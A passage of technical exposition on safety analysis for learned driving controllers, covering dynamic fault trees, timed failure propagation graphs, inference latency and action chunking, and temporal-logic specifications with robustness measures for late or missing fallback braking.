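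In the real car the brake would never engage, so the first result is correct. An analyst who draws this tree has to check which rule the software applies, because the diagram looks the same whichever it is.

Spare parts cause a similar problem. If one trigger disables two main parts that share a spare, the semantics must specify which part gets it. This choice is random in some semantics and left open in others. A few trees have no consistent semantics. In one, a strict POR gate fails because A has failed before B, and the gate's failure then triggers B's failure. If the trigger makes the failures of A and B count as simultaneous, the gate should never have failed and B should still be working. Junges and colleagues exclude such trees as ill-formed.

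### A fault tree study of vehicle guidance

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, applied these gates to automated driving in cooperation with BMW. The system they analysed has three functions: it perceives the surroundings, plans a trajectory and controls the actuators, such as the brakes. They considered three ways to keep it going after a fault:

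- Three copies of the whole path from perception to actuators run in parallel, and a voter eliminates a single wrong one.
- A comfortable "nominal" path runs alongside a simpler safety path, which takes over if the nominal trajectory is outside the safe range.
- A main path detects its own hardware faults, and a switch then activates a fallback path in cold standby.

The last design closely resembles the running example, with the switch in place of the monitor. Ghadhab and colleagues model it with a PAND gate because the switch causes a failure only if its mechanism breaks before the main path does.

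Each fault tree had three layers: the system, its functional blocks and the hardware. The upper two were written by hand, and a program connected them to the hardware layer through functional dependencies. This made it easy to move functions to other processors and compare the results. The eight test scenarios used assumed failure rates, for example 10⁻⁷ per hour for each sensor and actuator and 10⁻⁵ per hour for permanent faults in the main computing platforms. These rates do not describe any real BMW system.

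| Scenario | Basic events | States in the model | Probability of failure in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Three paths and a voter | 76 | 5,377 | 0.016 |
| II. Nominal path, safety path on two processors | 70 | 5,953 | 0.010 |
| III. Nominal path, safety path on one self-checking processor | 57 | 1,153 | 0.012 |
| IV. Main path and cold fallback | 57 | 385 | 0.010 |
| V. Nominal and safety paths on a single platform | 58 | 193 | 0.060 |
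| VI. As II, without a separate integration unit | 65 | 1,201 | 0.011 |
| VII. As II, with more sensors, actuators, platforms and buses | 96 | 109,369 | 0.017 |
| VIII. As VII, with still more platforms | 114 | 5,179,105 | 0.017 |

Scenarios II and IV performed best, and almost equally well. Putting both paths on one platform, as in scenario V, made failure six times as likely as in scenario II. The average failure probabilities lie between 1 and 6 in a million per hour, at least a hundred times the limit of 10⁻⁸ that the study quotes for the strictest safety level in the automotive standard ISO 26262. Because the rates are invented, these results cannot be used to judge the designs.

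Most of the risk came from failures that occur before the car has switched to reduced operation. In scenario IV, the probability of such a failure is about 0.010 over the lifetime. If the car may drive for at most one hour after the switch, failures during that hour add only 6.5 in a billion. This is partly because all four actuators have to work in every scenario except the two largest, which need seven. At the assumed failure rate, four actuators contribute about 0.004 regardless of the order in which failures occur. Ghadhab and colleagues do not compare their totals with those of a static tree, so we cannot tell from the study how much the PAND gates changed them. They do report results about degraded operation, and they say a static tree cannot give most of these.

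Ghadhab and colleagues chose a sequence enforcer in one place where a PAND gate might seem natural. A hardware safety mechanism covers most faults, and a covered fault is dangerous only if the mechanism has already failed. With a PAND gate, one covered fault that occurs while the mechanism works would make the gate permanently fail-safe, so later faults would appear harmless even after the mechanism had failed. The sequence enforcer avoids this problem, though they add that a PAND gate might be better for other purposes.

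Two assumptions limit what the study can show about learned controllers. Ghadhab and colleagues treat the functional blocks as free of systematic internal faults, so perception fails only if its hardware or its input does. The model therefore excludes cases where a neural network misses a pedestrian despite working hardware and correct input. They also assume that the hardware recovers completely from brief faults, and they include such a fault only if it leads directly to a system failure.

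### The cost of analysis

Most tools for dynamic fault trees build a Markov chain, in which each state represents the failures so far and each transition is a possible next failure. If order matters, the states must also include the order of those failures. Ten basic events have 1,024 possible sets of failures but 9,864,101 possible ordered lists, counting the empty one. The tools therefore merge states wherever the order makes no difference. In scenario IV of the vehicle study, this and other reductions left only 385 states for 57 basic events. How much the reductions help depends heavily on the structure of the tree. Scenario VIII has 18 more basic events than scenario VII but 47 times as many states.

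An analyst can also explore only part of the chain. Ghadhab and colleagues do this and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability by counting every unexplored branch as a failure, and a lower bound by counting none of them. The exact value lies between the two. For scenario VIII, they needed 206,410 of the 5.2 million states and 12 seconds to get within 1 per cent.

Another approach is to divide the tree and build a Markov chain only for the parts with dynamic gates. Schilling points out that those parts have to be small and independent of the rest, which rules out order conditions between events in distant branches. He also objects that Markov chains lose some of the benefits of fault trees, such as real cut sets. His own method calculates probabilities from the minimal sequences without building a Markov chain.

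The algebraic methods also have drawbacks. A cut set of ten events can produce about 3.6 million sequences if every order is dangerous and the analyst lists them separately. Edifor's formulas for Pandora's gates require constant failure rates, so he uses simulation for other distributions. Simulation is slow for rare events. He ran five million trials to estimate a probability of about 0.0006 for the static tree of a hospital power supply. Proofs in HOL4 cover general distributions and contain no rounding errors, but a person has to guide them.

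*Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis*, a 2017 report by Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues, combines the two approaches. They simplified five benchmark trees with the algebraic laws, proved in HOL4 that the simplified trees were equivalent to the originals, and passed them to Storm to calculate the probabilities. The models had up to six times fewer states, and the analysis ran up to 133,000 times faster, not counting the time a person spends on the proofs. Because Storm works with Markov models, using it again restricts the analysis to constant failure rates. Constant rates are a reasonable approximation for many electronic parts, but a policy's rate of unsafe commands can change within minutes as the car leaves a motorway and enters a town.

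## Delays in failure propagation and in the controller itself

Most order gates ignore how much time separates two events, so they cannot express that a brake engaged too late. Timed failure propagation graphs (TFPGs) address this by giving each step from a failure to its effects a minimum and a maximum delay. Aerospace engineers have used TFPGs for spacecraft, including the European Space Agency's Solar Orbiter.

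### Nodes, edges and modes

*Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) describes the two kinds of node in a TFPG. Failure modes are the original faults, and discrepancies are their effects, such as "the car is off its safe path". Each edge leads from a cause to an effect and is labelled with the range of time the failure takes to propagate and the system modes in which it can propagate. An edge is active while its source node is active and the system is in one of those modes. If a mode change deactivates the edge partway through, the propagation stops.

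A discrepancy combines its incoming edges with either OR or AND semantics. Suppose a monitor has a camera and a radar, and the loss of either sensor takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to affect the monitor. The camera fails at 2.0 seconds and the radar at 5.0. If the monitor needs both sensors, "monitor blind" is an OR discrepancy and begins between 2.1 and 2.3 seconds. If either sensor is enough, it is an AND discrepancy and begins between 5.1 and 5.3 seconds.

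### The car's deadline as a sum of delays

The 0.5-second deadline in the running example was one number for one situation. Suppose that the car now drives more slowly, so that an unsafe command takes longer to become dangerous, and that the analyst gives ranges instead of single values:

| From | To | Delay | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: unsafe command | Car off its safe path | 0.2–0.6 s | Policy driving |
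| Car off its safe path | Braking no longer helps | 1.0–2.0 s | Policy driving |
| Braking no longer helps | Crash | Any | Policy driving, fallback braking |

When the fallback brake engages, the car switches from "policy driving" to "fallback braking". This deactivates the first two edges, so the failure goes no further. The latest time at which braking still helps is between 1.2 and 2.6 seconds after the unsafe command, so the brake has to engage within 1.2 seconds to be safe in every case.

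The monitor takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to detect the command, and the brake takes another 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to engage. The whole response takes at most 1.1 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.1 seconds. (Temporal logic has a measure for such margins, called time robustness.)

The graph needs no separate gate for the monitor's breakdown, M. If M happens before the monitor has triggered the brake, the mode never changes and the failure propagates to a crash. If M happens after the brake has engaged, as in run 2, the edges are already inactive. The graph also covers a breakdown just after the unsafe command, which the condition "M before P" misses. It does not determine when the mode changes, so the analyst must get the response time from another source.

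If the monitor shares a computer with other software that adds up to 0.2 seconds of latency, the response takes between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds. The slowest response then comes after the earliest point at which braking stops helping, so failure becomes possible but not certain. It is possible whenever the added latency can exceed 0.1 seconds, and it would be certain only if the latency always exceeded 2.2 seconds.

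The intervals alone do not show how likely the failure is. If the five delays are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its interval, about 9 in a million unsafe commands lead to late braking. But an overloaded computer might slow detection, braking and everything else at once. With the same intervals, if all three response delays are at their maximum, about 1 in 80 unsafe commands lead to late braking.

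### Checking the graph

Bozzano separates checks on the graph alone from checks against a model of the system. Three concern the graph alone:

- **Possibility**: at least one run of the graph matches a given scenario.
- **Necessity**: a given condition holds in every run.
- **Consistency**: the constraints do not contradict one another. An AND discrepancy whose two inputs are active only in different modes, for instance, could never occur.

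A program called an SMT solver can make these checks by searching for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. For the car, with a and b as the two propagation delays, d for detection, e for engaging the brake and l for the added latency, failure means

a + b < d + e + l

The solver can satisfy this inequality with a = 0.2, b = 1.0, d = 0.4, e = 0.7 and l = 0.2, so failure is possible. To test whether failure is necessary, the solver searches for values that violate the inequality. It finds some, for example the longest propagation delays with the fastest response, so failure is not necessary.

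Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues write in *SMT-Based Validation of Timed Failure Propagation Graphs* that engineers relied mainly on testing to check a TFPG before such methods existed. Testing easily misses rare combinations. With the independent delays above, 10,000 random tests would have a more than 90% chance of finding no late brake.

A graph can pass all three checks and still describe the car inaccurately. Checking it against the car requires a system model, which describes in more detail how the system moves and responds. In *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*, Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2015) call a TFPG complete if it contains at least as many behaviours as the system. If the car can leave its safe path 0.1 seconds after an unsafe command, a graph with a minimum delay of 0.2 seconds is incomplete and its 1.2-second deadline is too long.

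Very wide intervals make completeness easy to achieve. An edge with a delay between zero and infinity excludes nothing, but it also gives no deadline. *Automated Verification and Tightening of Failure Propagation Models*, by Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, therefore also checks whether the bounds are tight, meaning as narrow as they can be without excluding a real behaviour. Engineers mostly build these graphs by hand, but *Automated Synthesis of Timed Failure Propagation Graphs*, by Bittner, Bozzano and Cimatti, gives a method for constructing one from the system model once an analyst has listed the failure modes and discrepancies.

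The monitor's detection time needs a specification too. Bozzano describes three forms of alarm requirement: the alarm comes exactly n steps after the condition, within n steps after it, or eventually. The car needs the second form, with n = 4 for its 0.4-second deadline, because "eventually" would permit an alarm after the crash. Every unsafe command must lead to an alarm within four steps, and every alarm must follow an unsafe command from the last four steps. The sensors determine whether any monitor can meet this requirement. If a safe and an unsafe command produce identical sensor readings for the first half second, no algorithm can tell them apart within 0.4 seconds.

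All of this works best when physics limits the delays. A brake of known design takes a predictable time to build up pressure, but a neural policy's computing time depends on its size, its hardware and what else that hardware is running.

### Pending outputs

A policy's action reaches the wheels some time after the observation it is based on, because the camera has to deliver its image, software has to prepare it, and the network has to compute an action, a step called inference. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports inference times for a range of published driving models, measured on an otherwise idle workstation graphics card. The table gives five of these models, with the last two columns calculated for the car's 0.1-second control step and a speed of 15 metres per second.

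| Model | Benchmark score | Median inference time | Pending outputs | Distance driven meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.1 | 69 ms | 1 | 1.0 m |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 85 ms | 1 | 1.3 m |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.4 | 513 ms | 6 | 7.7 m |
| DriveVA-5B | 91.2 | 947 ms | 10 | 14.2 m |
| Curious-VLA-3B | 89.8 | 4,067 ms | 41 | 61.0 m |

The scores are out of 100 and combine safety, comfort and progress on recorded drives. The highest-scoring model takes almost a second to compute a plan.

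Pending outputs are those whose observations the controller has already received but which have not yet taken effect. If the latency is τ and the control period is δ, their number is

k = ⌈τ/δ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues treat the controller as a delayed decision process, in which the newest available output is always k steps old. To predict what the car will do next, an analyst needs to know its position and speed and also the k actions on their way. If the policy chooses among three actions, each physical state comes with 3ᵏ possible queues, which is 729 for k = 6 and 59,049 for k = 10.

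Further training does not change k. The policy can learn to extrapolate, for example by steering for where the car will be in half a second, but it cannot respond to a pedestrian who steps out after the last image it received. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish a latency gap, which requires faster computation or a different control loop, from a gap in the training data.

The effect of a delay also depends on what the car does while it waits for the next output. If it holds the last command, such as a fixed steering angle, any error grows until that output arrives. It can instead keep following the last planned path and correct the steering with fresh measurements of its own position. If this tracking makes errors shrink over time, the loss is at most proportional to how far out of date the plan is.

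### Action chunks

Many policies compute several future actions at once, called an action chunk, so that the robot has something to do during the next inference. In the simplest arrangement, the controller takes a new observation when it begins to execute a chunk, computes the next chunk in the meantime, and switches when the current one ends. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, this gives:

| Actions per chunk | Longest inference time without a gap | Slowest reaction to a change |
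|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |

The controller can take up to two chunks to react. If a pedestrian steps out just after an observation, the next chunk will still be based on an observation of an empty road. The controller takes its next observation one chunk later and acts on it one chunk after that. A longer chunk gives the network more time to compute, but it also makes the car act on old information for longer.

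Suppose inference takes 0.3 seconds. A chunk of two actions runs out 0.1 seconds before the next chunk is ready, so each chunk needs at least three actions. With four, the car can take up to 0.8 seconds to react. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the car had to begin braking within 0.75 seconds, so it could start braking too late even if the network always finished inference on time.

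A controller can react sooner by switching as soon as a new chunk is ready. Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *SAIL*, a system that makes robot arms work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The arm follows the old chunk during inference, then discards the rest. With the car's figures and back-to-back inference, the slowest reaction falls to 0.6 seconds, regardless of the chunk's length. But successive chunks can disagree, which makes the motion jerky. *SAIL* therefore computes each new chunk to continue the old one, unless the arm has strayed too far from its planned path for the old chunk to be a useful guide.

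Latency also limits how fast the arm can move, because a faster arm uses up its actions sooner. The arm will run out of actions unless each one lasts longer than the delay divided by the number of usable actions in the chunk. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a chunk of 16 actions, 4 of which overlap with the previous chunk, each action must last more than 0.025 seconds.

Long chunks make late inference harder to notice. Suppose the car switches chunks as soon as they arrive, and one inference takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A chunk of ten or more actions can cover the delay, so the car drives on smoothly, although its reaction can now take 1.1 seconds. A log of commands shows one on time in every control step. To find the problem, an analyst needs a trace that records which observation each action came from.

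### Experiments with added latency

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports latency measurements on a real robot arm that inserts pegs, screws in table legs and assembles drawers. The arm's policy receives images from three cameras and issues ten commands a second. Sensing took about 30 milliseconds, processing 5 and inference 5, for a total of about 40. At this delay, the arm moved smoothly and inserted the peg in 85 per cent of trials. When Yin and colleagues raised the inference time to 60 milliseconds, the arm began to jitter and its performance fell substantially. They do not report a success rate for the slower version.

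With the other delays unchanged, the slower version took about 95 milliseconds in total, still less than the 100 milliseconds between commands. Both versions had one pending output, so k did not capture the change that mattered. Both would also have met a requirement that "each action is ready before the next control step".

The same policy did worse with action chunks than with single actions. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because assembly depends on small, quick corrections, which chunks delay.

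Other tasks allow longer delays. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) delayed a robot's decisions in simulated manipulation tasks. Their baseline model scores all the possible next phases of a task in one pass. A language model that writes out its decision piece by piece takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long.

| Decision latency | Tasks completed |
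|---|---|
| 1 to 5 times the baseline | about 88% |
| 10 times | 52% |
| 20 times | 28% |

Delays of up to five times the baseline made almost no difference. At ten times the baseline, the scene had often changed before the decision was ready. Song and colleagues report the delays only as multiples, so the experiment does not give a deadline in seconds for another robot.

They also simulated a processor on which an eight-billion-parameter language model and a small motor controller run together. The motor controller missed 74 per cent of its deadlines when each of the language model's computations ran to completion. Faster memory alone reduced this only to 72 per cent. The misses stopped when the controller could also interrupt the language model at fixed points and the robot made its routine decisions in a single pass. The motor controller had been fast enough all along, and its delay came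 from waiting for the processor. (Deadline misses can also enter a fault tree as events, as in a 2023 study of emergency braking.)

A missed deadline can be much more serious in driving. Huang and colleagues tested SimLingo, one of the leading models on a simulated driving benchmark, with a deadline shorter than its latency, and it collided on 80 to 90 per cent of the routes. They then chose a model for a full-scale vehicle, rejecting any candidate whose latency exceeded the deadline, however high its score. This ruled out the two highest-scoring models, neither of which completed a trip when tested on the vehicle. The selected model passed four of five trips. This result supports checking latency before score, but five trips are too few to establish that the vehicle is safe.

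### Guarantees for any delay

If nobody can bound the latency, a proof that holds for every delay would be valuable. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, give one for a restricted class of systems. With a single delay τ, the system has the form

dx/dt = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + BΦ(Cx(t − τ))

Here x is the state, Φ is the neural network, and the matrices A₀, A₁, B and C describe the process it controls. For every constant delay, the state returns to its target at an exponential rate if these assumptions hold:

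1. Apart from the network, the process is linear.
2. The network's output lies between γ₁y and γ₂y for every input y in a stated range.
3. The off-diagonal entries of A₀ are not negative, and neither are any entries of B, C and A₁ + Bγ₁C. A state that starts without negative values then never acquires any.
4. The matrix A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.
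5. The state has had no negative values during the period before the start that the delay covers.

The third assumption explains why the delay does no harm. Delayed feedback usually causes trouble when a correction arrives after the error has gone and pushes the system past its target. In this class, the network's correction can weaken the delayed growth term but never outweigh it, so the correction cannot cause overshoot.

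Their example has three states and a network with bounds of −3 and −2.44. Every entry of A₁ is 3, so every entry of A₁ + Bγ₁C is exactly 0, the lowest value the assumption permits. Simulations with delays of up to 16 seconds agreed with the theorem. The check took less than a tenth of a millisecond. An established method took about 2 seconds when the delay was 0.07 seconds and could not certify the system when the delay was 0.7 seconds.

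The theorem guarantees that the system settles, but it does not set a time limit. Suppose the three states in the example start out equal and the network's output is always −2.44 times its input. The error then halves about every 0.2 seconds without delay, but about every 10 seconds with a delay of 16 seconds. Both systems are stable, but only the one without delay could meet a deadline of 1.2 seconds.

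A car's steering does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The car's position relative to the centre of its lane can be positive or negative, and a late correction can carry it from one side to the other. The controller's inference time also varies from one step to the next, whereas the theorem covers only constant delays.

### Why one delay interval is not enough

To put a learned controller into a TFPG, an analyst has to choose a minimum and a maximum for its delay, and the maximum is harder to choose. Huang and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the latency from camera image to finished plan, measured on the vehicle's own hardware in normal operation. This is more realistic than the median inference time on an idle computer, but one plan in twenty still comes later, so a controller that plans ten times a second would exceed the maximum every two seconds on average.

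A graph with that maximum is incomplete because it excludes some behaviours of the real system. Raising the maximum to the longest observed latency helps only until a longer one occurs, and it can make the graph useless. If the maximum is 4 seconds because the computer once stalled for that long, the possibility check finds a failure in every design, even those that would almost never fail.

System modes partly solve this problem. The analyst can distinguish "computer idle" from "computer busy" and give each its own response time. The car would respond within 1.1 seconds when the computer is idle and within 1.3 seconds when it is busy, so only the busy mode could lead to a crash. Engineers could then prevent that mode or make the car slow down in it. This approach suits Song and colleagues' processor because engineers know that the language model's computations cause the delay and can control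 them. It works less well if the delay depends on the scene, for instance because a crowded junction leads the model to write a longer answer.

Modes also do not help if latency changes what the policy does. An edge delay makes an effect happen later but does not change the failure itself. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, 55 milliseconds of extra latency made the arm jitter, so the policy issued commands it would not otherwise have issued. If the same happened in the car, slow inference would make the brake late and also make event P more frequent. An analyst could draw an edge from "slow inference" to "unsafe command", but its label would give only a minimum and a maximum delay, not how much more often the policy goes wrong.

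## Temporal logic formulas for ordered and late failures

A timed failure propagation graph describes how failures spread through a system, so building one requires a model of that system. A temporal logic formula describes a trace, so an analyst can check whether it holds for any recorded run without knowing how the policy chose its actions. A single formula can also specify both the order of events and a delay.

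### Operators on a short trace

Suppose a trace has six control steps, numbered 0 to 5. P is true only at step 2, when the policy issues an unsafe command. B is true at steps 4 and 5, when the fallback brake is engaged. Temporal operators build longer statements from P and B, and each statement is itself true or false at every step:

| Operator | Meaning | Example | True at steps |
|---|---|---|---|
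| Next: X φ | φ is true at the following step | X P | 1 |
| Eventually: F φ | φ is true now or at some later step | F P | 0, 1, 2 |
| Always: G φ | φ is true now and at every later step | G B | 4, 5 |
| Until: φ U ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | (not P) U B | 3, 4, 5 |
| Once: once φ | φ is true now or was true at some earlier step | once P | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, so this trace satisfies F P and none of the other four examples. The first four operators, together with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →), make up linear temporal logic, or LTL. "Once" refers to the past, which helps with conditions about what has already gone wrong.

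Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must still be true at the step where ψ is true. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) requires φ only before that step, as in the table, while *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) requires it at that step too. Under the first definition, the trace satisfies (not P) U P, because no unsafe command comes before the first one. Under the second, no trace can satisfy it, because P would have to be both true and false in the same step. Anyone who copies a formula from one tool to another has to check which definition applies.

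### Time bounds and traces that end too soon

LTL formulas can refer to the number of steps between events but not to the elapsed time. Metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to an operator, so a formula can limit the time between events. F[0,1.2] B means that the brake is engaged at some moment in the next 1.2 seconds, and G[0,1.2] not B means that it stays off throughout. Signal temporal logic (STL) has the same time bounds and builds its predicates from real-valued signals. Each predicate has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state. For example, "the brake is engaged" could be written as "brake pressure minus 30 bar is at least zero".

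STL needs only one temporal operator, "until" (U), for statements about the future. F[a,b] φ is short for true U[a,b] φ, and G[a,b] φ is short for not F[a,b] not φ.

According to *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025), researchers first studied temporal logics on infinite traces and later defined versions for finite ones. Real recordings are finite, and some stop before a deadline has passed. Suppose the policy issues an unsafe command at 9.5 seconds and the recording stops at 10.0 with the brake still not engaged. The brake might have engaged at 10.2 seconds or never, so we cannot tell from the recording whether it was late.

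One solution is to check only the recorded steps. "Not B" is true at all of them, so G[0,1.2] not B counts as true and the run counts as a failure. This may be too strict, since the car might have braked in time after the recording ended. Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, extend each trace at both ends by repeating its first and last values indefinitely. This gives the same result here, because the brake stays off after the recording ends. Padding can also add events that never happened. If the last recorded command is unsafe, the padded trace repeats it forever.

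Rodionova and colleagues assume that the trace is long enough to decide the formula. An analyst can ensure this by restricting which commands the formula covers. On a 10-second recording, F[0,8.8] (P and G[0,1.2] not B) never needs data from after the end. This formula doesn't cover the command at 9.5 seconds, which remains undecided, so the test should either run for another 1.2 seconds or report that command separately.

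### The running example as formulas

With the slower car's deadline of 1.2 seconds, a late or missing fallback is

F(P and G[0,1.2] not B)

This formula is true when, at some point, the policy issues an unsafe command and the brake stays off for the next 1.2 seconds. Its negation, G(P → F[0,1.2] B), is the safety requirement that the brake be engaged within 1.2 seconds of every unsafe command.

The condition that the monitor breaks down before the first unsafe command is

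(not P) U (M and not P and F P)

The formula holds when no unsafe command occurs until a step where the monitor is down, the current command is safe, and an unsafe command follows later. It corresponds to a strict PAND gate because a monitor breakdown in the same step as the first unsafe command does not count. Without "F P", which requires the later unsafe command, the formula corresponds to a strict POR gate. Both definitions of "until" give the same result here because "not P" also appears on the right-hand side.

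A third formula covers any unsafe command while the monitor is down:

F(M and P)

This assumes that M is latched. If the log records only the moment of the breakdown, the analyst can latch M in the formula by writing F(P and once M).

The table shows the results of applying the three formulas to five runs. The first three are the original runs, and run 3 is now safe because the deadline is longer. In run 4, the brake stops the car after the first unsafe command, and the car starts moving again at 12 seconds. In run 5, the unsafe command lasts one step, and the monitor breaks down just after it.

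| Run | M | P | B | Late or missing fallback | M before first P | Any P while M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 2.0 s | at 5.0 s | never | true | true | true |
| 2 | from 9.0 s | at 5.0 s | from 5.3 s | false | false | false |
| 3 | never | at 5.0 s | from 5.9 s | false | false | false |
| 4 | from 30.0 s | at 5.0 s and 40.0 s | 5.3–12.0 s | true | false | true |
| 5 | from 5.2 s | at 5.0 s | never | true | false | false |

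The two order formulas give different results on run 4. The monitor was working at the first unsafe command but not at the second, so "M before first P" is false for the whole run, while F(M and P) is true. A PAND gate also misses the second command. F(M and P) covers every command, so it suits a policy that may fail repeatedly.

Only the first formula is true in all three dangerous runs, so a pass-or-fail check doesn't need the order formulas. They are still useful for sorting the failures, because a monitor that was already broken in run 1 needs a different repair from one that was merely slow.

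The monitor's alarm requirement needs both future and past operators. If A stands for the alarm, G(P → F[0,0.4] A) rules out late alarms, and G(A → once[0,0.4] P) rules out alarms without a recent unsafe command.

### Unsafe control actions as formulas

STPA analysts describe unsafe control actions in ordinary language, and translating these descriptions into formulas by hand can introduce mistakes. Petzold and von Hanxleden give a translation rule for each of six types of unsafe control action. Their method starts from a context table, which lists combinations of values for the variables in the controller's model of its surroundings. The analyst marks the combinations in which an action is hazardous. In the formulas below, c means that the context holds and a means that the controller sends the action. Each formula is the requirement that prevents the hazard.

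| Type | Formula | Requirement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(c → not a) | Never send the action in this context. |
| Not provided | (c → N) and G((not c and X c) → X N), where N = (a R c) and F a | Send the action at least once each time the context holds. |
| Too late | (c → a) and G(not c → X(c → a)) | Send the action in the first step of the context. |
| Too early | G((not c and X c) → not a) | Do not send the action in the step just before the context begins. |
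| Applied too long | G((c and a) → X(not c → not a)) | Stop the action when the context ends. |
| Stopped too soon | G((c and a) → X(not a → not c)) | Do not stop the action while the context still holds. |

The formula a R c, where R means "release", requires the context to last at least until the controller sends the action, so a context that ends before the action violates the formula. F a requires the action to come eventually, even if the context lasts forever. The separate clauses at the start of the "not provided" and "too late" formulas cover a context that already holds in the first step.

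Petzold and von Hanxleden wrote the timing rules because they disagreed with those of an earlier method by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues. The older rule for "too late" was

G((c → a) and not (c U a))

The first part requires the action whenever the context holds. If c and a are true together, c U a is also true, so the second part fails. The rule is therefore violated in every run where the context arises, even if the controller responds at once. The older rule for "not provided", G(c → a), can be satisfied but requires the action at every step where the context holds. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that this also covers late and interrupted actions, and they require the action only once.

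Their own rule for "too late" allows no delay. If c means that the policy has issued an unsafe command, the monitor would break the rule every time, because it needs 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to detect one. If c instead means that the monitor has detected the command, the monitor can satisfy the rule, but the detection time no longer counts, so a detection after 3 seconds would pass. This second meaning fits a context table better, because the table describes what the controller knows. For the first meaning, replacing "a" with "F[0,0.4] a" in the rule solves the problem.

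The rule for "too early" checks only the last step before the context begins, so a brief braking command two steps earlier still satisfies it. None of the six types covers wrong order, so the earlier requirement that the monitor cut off the policy before braking needs its own formula, such as G(B → once C), where C means that the monitor has cut off the policy. To also rule out cutoff and braking in the same step, the analyst can write (not B) U (C and not B), provided that the brake engages at some point in the run.

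A model checker can test a software model against the formulas and return a trace that violates them. Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate a new state machine directly from the formulas, after the analyst has resolved any contradictions between them. Generating the state machine could work for the monitor, because engineers write its logic themselves. A neural policy's behaviour comes from training, so the formulas are mainly useful for testing it.

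### Logics for asking questions about fault trees

Some logics describe the fault tree itself. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022) defines a language for questions that analysts would otherwise answer by altering the tree. Its basic statements are the tree's events and gates. Its formulas can fix an event as failed or working, specify minimal cut sets, and quantify over all combinations of failures.

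In the tree "crash = (M AND P) OR L", M means that the monitor has failed, and L means that a working monitor triggers the brake too late. The query ∀(M ⇒ crash) checks whether the monitor's failure always leads to a crash. It is false, because M alone does not cause one. The query MCS(crash[M ↦ 1]) returns the minimal cut sets that remain once the monitor has failed, which are {P} and {L}. If an analyst proposes a set of events that is not a cut set, an algorithm can produce a counterexample showing which further failures are necessary.

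*PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) adds probabilities. With the failure rates used earlier for PAND gates, the query Pr(M and P | M) gives 0.63 for 1,000 hours of driving. This is the probability that an unsafe command also occurs, given that the monitor breaks down. The probability that the command comes after the breakdown is 0.27, but PFL has no query for it.

Both papers state that their logics do not yet consider time, and both allow only AND, OR and voting gates. The 2022 paper mentions Pandora as an earlier logic for ordered events but criticises it for lacking a formal definition. Other researchers use temporal logic to check fault trees, but their formulas refer to states of the underlying Markov model, which are hard to relate to the events in the analyst's tree. A later extension, *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025), applies the same approach to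 trees that also contain attacks and defences. An analyst still has to write a formula about traces to specify the order of M and P.

### Space robustness

A true-or-false result does not show how close a run came to failure. Space robustness replaces it with a number, ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

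| Formula | Space robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ or ψ | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, over the same t′, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to but not including t′) |

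The robustness of an "and" formula is the minimum of its two parts' robustness values, because the formula fails if either part fails. "Always" likewise takes the minimum over time. If a car has to stay in its lane for three seconds and its closest distance to the edge in that time is 0.4 metres, the robustness of "always in lane" is 0.4 metres.

This robustness score is a poor measure of lateness. Suppose the brake counts as engaged at 30 bar and its pressure jumps from 0 to 45 bar when it engages. The robustness of F[0,1.2] B is 15 bar whether the brake engages after 0.3, 0.9 or 1.1 seconds, so it doesn't show how close the brake came to missing the deadline. If the brake engages after 1.3 seconds, the robustness is −30 bar.

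### Time robustness

Time robustness measures how far events can move in time before the result changes. For a predicate p at time t, it is the longest time τ for which p keeps its current truth value, with a plus sign if p is true and a minus sign if p is false. There are three versions:

- Looking forward, p has to keep its value from t to t + τ. This measures how much earlier the predicate can shift.
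- Looking backward, p has to keep its value from t − τ to t. This measures how much later it can shift.
- Looking both ways, p has to keep its value from t − τ to t + τ.

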